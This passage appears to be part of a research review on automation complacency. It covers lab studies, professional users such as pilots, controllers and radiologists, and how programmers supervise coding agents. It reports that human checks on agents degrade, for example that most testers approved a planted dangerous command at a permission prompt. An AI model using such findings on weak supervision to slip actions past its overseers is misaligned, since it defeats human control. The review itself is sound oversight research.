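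The experiment with 88 students can help separate the two causes. Half of the participants saw a wrong diagnosis at the start. Within each half, some then saw five correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one, and others saw twenty. Participants who had seen the early failure were clearly less likely to accept the critical wrong diagnosis (two of 44, or 4.5%) than those who had not (nine of 44, or 20.4%). The length of the run made no significant difference. Among those who had not seen the early failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five successes and three of 22 after twenty, the opposite of what we would expect if long runs of success lulled people.

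So the first failure may be dangerous mainly because it is the first. With 22 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of a longer run of successes. Twenty successes in two hours are also very different from three months of successes, and Manzey and colleagues point out that in real work such effects develop over months and years. But their results don't support the idea that each additional success makes people check a little less.

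People also handle some kinds of first failure worse than others. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, gave people a diagnostic aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then without warning either disappeared or gave wrong advice. People took longer and became somewhat less accurate when the aid disappeared, but their accuracy fell much further when it was wrong. People can see that an aid has gone and fall back on their own judgement, but a wrong diagnosis looks just like a right one. By the same logic, an agent that crashes in its first week of real use is less dangerous than one that writes a confident report of work it did badly.

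Wrong advice generally harms decisions, so a poor result at an aid's first failure may not be due to its being the first. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman in which people using an aid decided less accurately than people without one when the aid's advice was wrong, most of all when it recommended a specific course of action. To isolate a first-failure effect, an experiment has to compare a first failure with a later one of the same kind, as the AutoCAMS experiments did.

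### What people learn from a failure

If the problem is that users haven't seen failures, trainers can show them some. Bahner and colleagues trained half of their participants with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter made sure they knew about the misses. For the other half, the aid handled all ten correctly. Both groups had heard the same warning that the aid could fail.

Experience led people to check more, which the warning had not done. In the minutes before a fault, while the aid reported that all was well, the experienced group opened about 19 readings a minute and the other group about 14. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 18.2% of the experienced group also missed it, compared with the 80% mentioned earlier.

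But the lesson did not extend to diagnoses. Both groups checked the aid's diagnoses equally incompletely, and both were about equally likely to accept its false diagnosis at the end. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the same research group that found the opposite. Participants who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system any more than other participants when the aid gave no alert.

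People learned to distrust the function that had failed them and kept relying on the other. Lee and See would call this high functional specificity, which is good to the extent that the two functions differ in reliability. It conflicts with Muir and Moray's finding that distrust spread between functions. The results may differ because Muir and Moray asked people for ratings, while the Berlin group counted clicks.

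This limits how much a user learns from an agent's failure. Someone who has caught her agent choosing the wrong emails to delete will probably check its choices more carefully, but these results give no reason to think she will also start watching for deletions it makes without asking. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every important function.

The protection seems to last for at least two hours. In the experiment with 88 students, those who saw one wrong diagnosis at the start made 97.4% of the necessary checks after that, compared with 92.0% for the other students. The difference showed no sign of shrinking during the session.

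### Why trust ratings say little about checking

The same experiment shows why asking people how much they trust an agent is a poor way to find complacent users. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, who first reported the results in *Misuse of automation*, compared people's trust ratings with their clicks. An early failure lowered both trust and complacency. Trust gradually recovered over about twenty correct diagnoses. (In the memory test by Yang and colleagues it took only about three, so the number clearly varies with the task.) But people continued to verify nearly everything even after they again rated the aid as highly as they had at the start.

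Slides from a 2021 National Academies event also report that the correlation between trust and dependence on automation is positive but often low, and they advise against using trust, which is easy to measure, as a substitute for dependence. For example, Jieun Lee found a correlation of 0.31 between trust and the use of an automatic pump, so trust accounted for about a tenth (0.31 squared) of the variation in use. Checking is a different behaviour from use, but there is no reason to expect its correlation with trust to be stronger.

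Workload and effort weaken the link between trust and monitoring, as they weaken the link between trust and reliance in general. A single trust rating also covers all of a system's functions, although the AutoCAMS participants plainly treated alarms and diagnoses separately. Someone whose employer requires her to verify every result may do so even if she trusts the system completely. And when researchers judge monitoring by whether a person caught one particular failure, chance strongly affects the result, which lowers its correlation with any other measure.

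The 1993 questionnaire about general attitudes to automation did no better. Its high scorers caught more failures when reliability was constant. *Automation induced complacency potential* describes a newer questionnaire, written because ideas about complacency had changed in the 25 years since the first. Ten questions tested online on 475 people fell into two separate scales, one about using automation to lighten one's workload. People who are glad to hand over work may still watch it carefully.

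### When a check is worth making

Moray's objection asks how much checking is enough, and for a single action a simple rule gives an approximate answer. A check is worth making when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance the action is wrong, *L* is the loss if a wrong action goes through, *d* is the chance the check catches the error, and *c* is the cost of checking. The left side is the loss a check prevents on average.

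Suppose the email agent that wrongly deletes one message in a thousand is working in a real inbox, where each mistake takes ten hours (600 minutes) to fix. Suppose also that a person checking proposed deletions recognises 80% of the bad ones. Each check then saves an average of 1/1000 × 600 × 0.8 = 0.48 minutes, or about 29 seconds, so a 10-second check is worth making.

In a test inbox full of mail that nobody needs, a wrong deletion does almost no harm. Even if it causes a minute of annoyance, a check saves about a twentieth of a second on average. A user who stops checking there is behaving sensibly, and Moray would not call her complacent.

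She makes a mistake if she checks the agent no more often on the real inbox than she did in the trial. The agent may still get one message in a thousand wrong, and she may know this from her trial. But an error could now lose her 600 minutes instead of one, so the same amount of checking is too little. Overconfidence in the agent would make the problem worse, but she can make this mistake without it.

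The other quantities matter too, as a few variations on the example show. In each, a check takes 10 seconds.

| Situation | *p* | *L* | *d* | Average saving per check | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test inbox | 1/1000 | 1 minute | 0.8 | 0.05 seconds | No |
| Real inbox | 1/1000 | 600 minutes | 0.8 | 29 seconds | Yes |
| Real inbox, inattentive check | 1/1000 | 600 minutes | 0.2 | 7 seconds | No |
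| Real inbox, better agent | 1/5000 | 600 minutes | 0.8 | 6 seconds | No |

The inattentive check corresponds to the AutoCAMS participants who opened the readings without taking them in. It takes time and catches little, so the user would do better to read properly or not check at all. The last row illustrates Moray's point with numbers. If the agent is reliable enough, the user is right not to check it, even when a mistake would lose her ten hours. Making deleted mail easy to restore would have a similar effect, by reducing *L*.

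Real inboxes also contain a mix of important and minor messages. Suppose losing one message in ten would lose her 600 minutes, and losing any of the others would lose her five. The average loss is then 64.5 minutes and a check saves about 3 seconds, so reading every proposal wastes time. Reading only the proposals that concern the important tenth is still well worthwhile, provided she can pick them out at a glance. An observer who saw her ignore 90% of what the agent did might well mistakenly call her complacent.

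The example also suggests why people who ought to check find it hard to keep doing so. Checking 50 proposed deletions takes a little over eight minutes a day, but there is an error to find on only about one day in 20. This is close to the pattern of unpunished shortcuts that Manzey and colleagues describe. A person can lose the habit of checking between errors without ever deciding that it isn't worthwhile.

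The rule assumes that errors are independent, but an agent that loses an instruction may get every message wrong from then on. It also assumes that the user knows *p*, which she learns largely by checking. If she checks nothing in the test inbox because mistakes there are harmless, she gives up her safest chance to find out how often the agent makes them.

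## Whether professional expertise protects against over-reliance

The people who skipped checks in the AutoCAMS experiments were students who had only just learned the task. Researchers have also tested pilots, air traffic controllers and radiologists, who have spent years learning what a problem looks like. These professionals usually catch more problems than novices do, but in most of the studies they still caught fewer with a faulty aid than they would have caught alone.

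Experts may catch more of the problems an aid misses than novices do and still over-rely on it. Suppose a novice working alone catches 60% of problems and an expert catches 90%. With an aid, they catch only 30% and 60% of the problems it misses. The expert still catches twice as many as the novice, but the aid has lowered both rates by 30 points. To test whether expertise protects against over-reliance, a study has to compare experts with the aid to experts without it.

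### Pilots

Singh and colleagues (1998) and Galster and Parasuraman (2001) reported that pilots detected more automation failures than non-pilots did but still showed complacency.

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, had crews handle an engine shutdown in a simulator. Some used a paper checklist and others used electronic ones, which can keep track of skipped items and display the state of the aircraft's systems. When the automated checklist was wrong, 75% of the pilots followed it, while 25% of those using paper made the same mistake. About 50 of the 75 percentage points can therefore be attributed to the automated checklist.

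The researchers also had some crews carry out the steps from memory. They concluded that working from memory discourages people from gathering information, much as an automated checklist does. This gives some reason to doubt that experience protects people, because people learn procedures by heart as they gain experience.

In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments appear on computer screens. Every pilot shut down an engine in response to a false alert. Afterwards, many remembered seeing evidence that confirmed the alert, although there had been none.

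Obeying an engine alert at once can be sensible, because waiting to check may be dangerous. The false memories are harder to defend, because a pilot who wrongly remembers seeing confirming evidence believes he checked and has no reason to check more carefully next time. Some AutoCAMS students similarly misreported readings they had just opened.

The researchers tried to make some of the pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. The researchers found this only when they went back over the data, and it may just mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. The finding gives little support to the idea that an employer can improve checking by telling staff they will answer for the results.

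*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students, all novices, did a simplified version of such work. They tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid missed six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always right.

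Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it didn't announce, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none. They made these errors even though they underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

Students using the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students working alone. The aid caused errors that people would not have made by themselves, but it prevented more. The pilots had different tasks, so comparing their error rates with the students' can't measure the effect of flying experience.

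### A second person and a warning

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone and found that crews were just as likely to miss events that an automated aid failed to report, and just as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss unreported events. In 2001 Mosier and her colleagues tested professional crews and found that neither a second crew member nor training instructions helped.

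The abstract of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is a little too strong, since training in one of these experiments did make people less likely to follow a wrong instruction, though not less likely to miss a problem the aid failed to flag. This difference makes sense because a wrong instruction appears on the screen, where a trained person can remember to question it, while a missing alert gives her no reminder to check for problems.

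### Air traffic controllers

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) had fully qualified, experienced controllers manage simulated traffic with and without an aid that predicted when two aircraft would come too close together. The pilot and non-pilot studies did not include this comparison.

When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had less mental work to do. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. Eye movement data may explain this result, because the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often when they had the aid.

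These controllers knew what a conflict looks like on radar, but that knowledge didn't help while they were looking elsewhere. The same shift of attention made participants miss failures in the 1993 flight simulation. The result rests on one conflict in a simulator, so it is weak evidence of how often working controllers would miss one. It does show that an aid can make fully skilled professionals miss conflicts they would otherwise have detected.

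### Radiologists

Radiology has the most direct evidence, because researchers can show the same images to readers with and without an aid. In 2004 Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Detection of cancers that the software had left unmarked fell from 46% without it to 21% with it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a similar result with newer technology. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader detects) fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. Both studies included a disproportionate number of the aid's misses, and the second had few readers. Even so, in both studies, professionals detected about half as many of the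 cases the aid missed when they used it as when they worked without it.

In two further experiments, researchers sorted radiologists by experience and gave them wrong positive advice. Sánchez reports the first, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

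The second study used real software. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans. In half of the scans, the software had flagged something harmless, such as a loop in a vessel. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The figures for Kim and colleagues below show how often readers said there was certainly no aneurysm where the software had wrongly flagged one.

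| Readers' experience | Dratsch: correct rating after right advice | Dratsch: correct rating after wrong advice | Kim: "certainly not present", without AI | Kim: "certainly not present", with false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In both experiments, the most experienced readers resisted wrong advice best, but to different degrees. In the mammogram study, they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time after bad advice, while the three neuroradiologists in the aneurysm study did not shift at all.

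The type of task may explain part of the difference. Sánchez suggests that people benefit from AI when it points to a specific spot that they can easily check. A neuroradiologist can look at a flagged vessel and see that it is only a loop. But a BI-RADS category sums up a judgement about the whole image, and checking it means making that judgement again. This explanation is a hypothesis, and Sánchez describes his broader version of it as one too.

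The aneurysm study is also small. Each group had three people who made 30 ratings between them, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced, for whom it found no change. The mammogram study uses performance after correct advice as its baseline, and that advice may have raised the scores. Without knowing how these readers would have done alone, we cannot tell how much of the drop came from being misled.

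Expertise may protect readers well against the software's false alarms but poorly against its misses. Kim and colleagues also did not test whether experts notice what the software misses. Many of their readers assumed that a commercial product must be tuned to miss very little, and they showed little concern about misses. The National Health Service readers' sensitivity fell when the software missed something.

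Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to order a follow-up for a finding the AI had flagged, even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. Their behaviour would look like automation bias even though their judgement was sound.

Other evidence suggests that the radiologists are not unusual. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. At least some of what people call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary difficulty of judging advice from a source that is usually right.

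### How much the susceptibility matters

In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, which is far more than a hospital would accept. The harm to accuracy depends heavily on that figure. If *q* is the share of suggestions that are wrong, a reader's average accuracy is

(1 − *q*) × accuracy after right advice + *q* × accuracy after wrong advice

By this calculation, very experienced readers would score 71.3% when 30% of the suggestions are wrong and 81.9% when 1% are wrong, which is almost the same as with perfect advice. Inexperienced readers would score 61.7% and 79.1%. The most experienced group therefore leads by almost ten points with the bad aid and by less than three with the good one. Experience helps here mostly when the advice is wrong, which is rare with a reliable aid.

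Real screening programmes have done well with AI. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Kim and colleagues' most experienced readers worked 23% faster with the software and were no less accurate. Moray would have pointed out that a professional who relies on a good aid is often making a reasonable choice. The laboratory results show what happens when the aid is wrong, which a good average result in a screening trial can obscure.

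### Knowing how AI fails

Someone like Yue has professional knowledge of AI and its errors, whereas a radiologist's training covers images. One trial comes close to testing whether knowledge like Yue's helps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions on three of the cases.

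About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The group offered flawed suggestions reasoned significantly less well. Patel, who writes a newsletter on medical AI, gives average scores of 73.3% for that group and 84.9% for the other. If all the harm came from the three cases with errors, the gap on those cases was about 23 points. The gap was probably larger among physicians who read the advice, because the average includes those who never consulted ChatGPT.

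Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, so untrained physicians might have done much worse. The trial shows only that the course did not make its graduates immune to over-reliance. A 20-hour course is also far less training than a career in AI alignment.

Physicians can also rely too little on AI. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without, and the difference was not significant. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself, so the physicians who had it failed to benefit from its better performance. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked poor questions, but nobody measured which. If dismissal was the reason, confidence in one's own expertise protects against bad advice partly by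 blocking good advice too, much as operators in the pasteurisation plant stayed with manual control when they trusted themselves more than the machine.

### Practice with the tool

All of these studies concern skill in the work or general knowledge of AI, rather than the experience with a particular tool that a user gains during a successful trial.

In 2001, Singh and colleagues gave people up to an hour of extra practice before they supervised the automation, but this did not reduce complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reviews the wider literature and concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency in either novices or experts. People spend months with an agent, so an experiment with at most an hour of extra practice can't rule out slower learning. However, the practice that did change people's checking in the Berlin experiments included failures.

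The radiology experiments don't show whether experience with an AI tool protects against over-reliance, because they grouped readers by years in the profession. A neuroradiologist with 18 years' experience may have used the aneurysm software for only an afternoon, so her resistance to its false alarms is evidence for the value of knowing about blood vessels, not of having used the tool.

Professional experience is an imperfect measure of skill. In a Norwegian colonoscopy trial, before any AI was introduced, doctors who had done fewer than 1,000 procedures found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients, compared with 28.3% for their more experienced colleagues (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The two groups had different patients, and the less experienced doctors may have overestimated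 the size of polyps. They may also have looked more carefully.

### Whether the skill survives

If skill in the work partly protects against over-reliance, it matters whether people keep that skill while a machine does part of the work. This has long been a concern in aviation. *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (Inside Science, 2014) reported on research suggesting that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the thinking skills they need in unexpected situations.

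The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight suspicious spots on the video as they work. In a 2025 study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, counting only the procedures that 19 experienced doctors had done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

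That is a drop of about a fifth among experienced doctors in a very short time. However, the study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in the patients or the season might account for some of the difference. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026) also advises interpreting it with care.

Pedersen and colleagues tested the question more directly by studying 5,013 colonoscopies that thirteen doctors performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. For each phase, the study measured the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

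| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more with AI, and neither group did significantly worse after the AI phase than before it. Three of the experienced doctors did better afterwards and three did worse, which is about what chance would produce.

The Norwegian result weakens the case for lasting damage but doesn't refute the Polish result. In the experienced Norwegian group, the data are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. Budzyń and colleagues' adjusted estimate was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, with a plausible range of 11% to 47%, which overlaps the Norwegian range. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to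 lose any skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise the possibility that some of them disliked it.

There is also evidence that doctors can learn from AI detection. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, concluded that doctors trained with it later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, though they compared only six doctors. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which detection without AI held steady after a hospital introduced AI, though doctors may have been improving over those years anyway.

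Differences in timing may explain much of this conflict. Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after the AI had gone, whereas Budzyń and colleagues measured it while the doctors were still using AI on other patients. Perhaps the doctors in the second study had lost no skill and had only got used to the AI pointing out polyps. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that such an effect may fade once the AI is removed. That would reassure a doctor who stops using the system more than someone who supervises one, because a supervisor has to spot errors herself while the system is in use.

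## How experienced users supervise AI agents

Programmers who use coding agents provide better evidence than pilots or doctors of how people's checking changes over months of using one tool. Programmers took up agents before most other professions, some start several sessions a day, and the software records what they approve and when they step in.

### More freedom and more interruptions

Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic. A user types a request, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic calls each stretch of work a turn. In early 2026 the agent asked permission before every action by default, but users could turn on auto-approve to let it act without asking.

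According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and interrupt it when something goes wrong. On this view, good supervision means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", which doesn't require approving every step.

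The rise in interruptions is evidence against the simplest account of complacency, in which people give an agent more freedom and stop watching it. But some of the rise may come from the auto-approve setting itself. Users who get permission prompts can stop the agent by refusing one, while users on auto-approve can stop it only by interrupting. As more people switched to auto-approve, interruptions would rise even if nobody corrected the agent more often.

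A rough calculation suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Assume that sessions with prompts on and off have equally many turns. If experience changed only the setting people used, they would interrupt about 1% of turns with prompts on and 21% with prompts off, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 21 = 9. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so experienced users probably interrupt more even at the same setting. Separate interruption rates for the two settings would show whether they do.

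The comparison also doesn't separate people whose behavior changed from people who were different from the start. Everyone in it had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the February report had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve in their first week than people who stopped after 20 sessions.

A count of interruptions does not show whether users caught the errors that mattered. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of cases, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users had enough help to continue alone. People also interrupt only when they notice something. A programmer may stop an agent that is editing the wrong file but overlook an incorrect tax rate in the code it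 writes.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* used the same figures to draw the less comforting conclusion that experienced users give agents more freedom without intervening much more often. Both descriptions are fair, because interruptions nearly doubled but about 91% of experienced users' turns still ran without one.

### Do people give agents too little freedom?

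Anthropic also argues that most people could safely give agents more freedom than they do, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that the 99.9th percentile of turn length nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, although new models came out during that time. Anthropic reasons that if autonomy depended only on what models could do, each release should have produced a jump.

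From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times staff intervened fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

The METR comparison is the weakest of these. Anthropic itself warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR measured how long a person would need to do a task, not how long the model worked, and its tests had no real-world consequences. An agent that fails at half of its five-hour tasks also needs supervision, unless its failures do little harm and are easy to spot.

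Short turns may reflect small requests. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is long enough to change a few lines of code. The figures are fair evidence that people ask agents for less than agents can do, but much weaker evidence that people watch them too closely. An average also doesn't show whether a user delegates too little on most days and far too much on one.

Anthropic treats both fewer interventions by its staff and more interruptions by experienced customers as good signs. Both readings could be right, because the staff figures track changes over time and the customer figures compare levels of experience. But if both a rise and a fall can count as good, how often people intervene is weak evidence of how well they supervise without some record of the errors.

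Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, provides better support for the idea of skilled delegation. Claude read the transcripts and rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules her script had to enforce. The agent typically took about five actions per request from a novice and about 12 per request from an expert. Sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time for novices and 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Experts were also more likely to rescue a session that ran into trouble (15% against 4%).

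People who gave the agent more to do per request tended to know the task. The expertise ratings are partly circular, though, because they depended in part on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. "Verified success" rested on evidence such as passing tests, saved work or an explicit thank-you, but the work could still contain an error that nobody has found yet. The February figures also measured experience by time spent with the agent, which is different from knowledge of the task.

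### What people do at the permission prompt

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that in practice let the agent run almost any command.

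A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a perfect supervisor would approve 97 commands in 100 if that many were safe and useful. Anthropic contrasts this rate with users' response to the agent's plans, which they reject 39% of the time. Users evidently do object when they have something substantial to read, but a plan also leaves more room for differences of taste than a command to list the files in a folder.

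Anthropic tested whether people read the prompts by hiring 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

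The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so some indifference was reasonable. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. Anthropic also had a reason to make the prompts look ineffective, because it published the result while announcing that an automated check would replace most of them. Even so, these factors would have to have distorted the result a great deal for 13.6% to be consistent with adequate supervision.

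Such a low detection rate makes checking less worthwhile. Suppose reading a prompt takes five seconds. If the reader would catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, the prompt is worth reading only when the average loss per unchecked command is more than about 37 seconds of work (5 ÷ 0.136). If the reader would catch 5%, the threshold is 100 seconds. An experienced user who switches the prompts off may therefore lose very little protection, as Anthropic's account of changing strategy implies, but only if she actually watches the agent's output.

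### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

GitHub, a site where programmers share code, also keeps a record of how people review agents' finished code. An agent can submit a pull request, a proposed change that a person reviews before it enters the project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents during about seven months of 2025.

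Approvals made up 30.1% of the earlier half of each person's reviews and 36.8% of the later half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in people's first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that, as their workload grows, reviewers get used to agents' code and inspect it less.

Approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The rise therefore can't be explained by reviewers going easier on everyone.

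Improvements in the agents could also explain why approval rose only for agents' code, since the companies behind them released updates throughout 2025. Yu and colleagues reply that approval depended much more on how many reviews a person had done than on the date, whereas an update reaches new and experienced reviewers on the same day. This is a reasonable point, but the two factors are hard to separate because each person's review count rises over time. Reviewers who also assign the agent its work may learn over the months what to ask for and how, so the code they see could improve with their experience too.

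The fall in comments is weaker evidence of less careful review than it looks. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). Yu and colleagues argue that people who had merely learned to trust the agent would have approved more while inspecting as deeply as before. But people often comment on a line because they have found something wrong with it, so better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers read every word.

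The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Much of that is probably waiting time, which suggests reviewers had a backlog. But a backlog alone should have made them rush through their colleagues' code as well as the agents', unless they saved their limited attention for code written by people.

These figures are consistent with habituation, but also with a mixture of better agents and busier reviewers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, so we can't tell whether the extra approvals were mistakes. Even in their last tenth of reviews, the reviewers approved only 42.4%, and 28% of reviewers became less likely to approve over the whole period.

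### An experiment with planted defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in code so that the researchers could tell which ones people missed. Each of the 36 programmers did six short Python tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In another two it failed the checks supplied with the task, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect, an error that passes the visible checks and that people find only by closer inspection. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

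One silent defect was in a program that added up members' bills. The program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The success rate rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced ones. Experience with agents, meaning how often people handed multi-step tasks to AI, made no detectable difference to how thoroughly they checked or how many defects they caught.

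Few other studies separate skill in the work from time with the tool, and here only skill helped. But the groups were very small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers. One more catch by the beginners would have raised their rate from 17% to 25%. With 36 people in all, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from time spent using agents. Participants also rated their own skill and experience.

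Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%). Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but in 23 of those the extra effort was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, participants produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't understand it, much like the AutoCAMS students who opened the right readings without taking them in.

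Between the two rounds of three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first-round solutions had performed. The table gives the number of silent-defect tasks in which participants reached each stage.

| Stage | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some extra check | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
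| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Participants checked about as often in the second round as in the first, but they chose better checks and understood the results better. Some of the improvement may have come from practice as well as from the feedback.

Seeing the agent fail visibly had a briefer effect. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure (50%), but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between (9%). A single success may have undone their extra caution.

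That result comes from 12 people in the first case and only six in the second. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, and the share of participants who fixed the defect ranged from 8% to 75% across them. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but they reasonably call the finding suggestive.

It also seems to conflict with the AutoCAMS experiment in which one early failure kept students checking for two hours. The kind of failure may explain the difference. The AutoCAMS students learned that the aid could be wrong without any outward sign, whereas a programmer whose code fails a check may learn that the checks catch the agent's mistakes. If so, people would get better at finding silent defects after learning that they had missed one. The improvement in the second round fits that explanation, though the experiment was not designed to test it.

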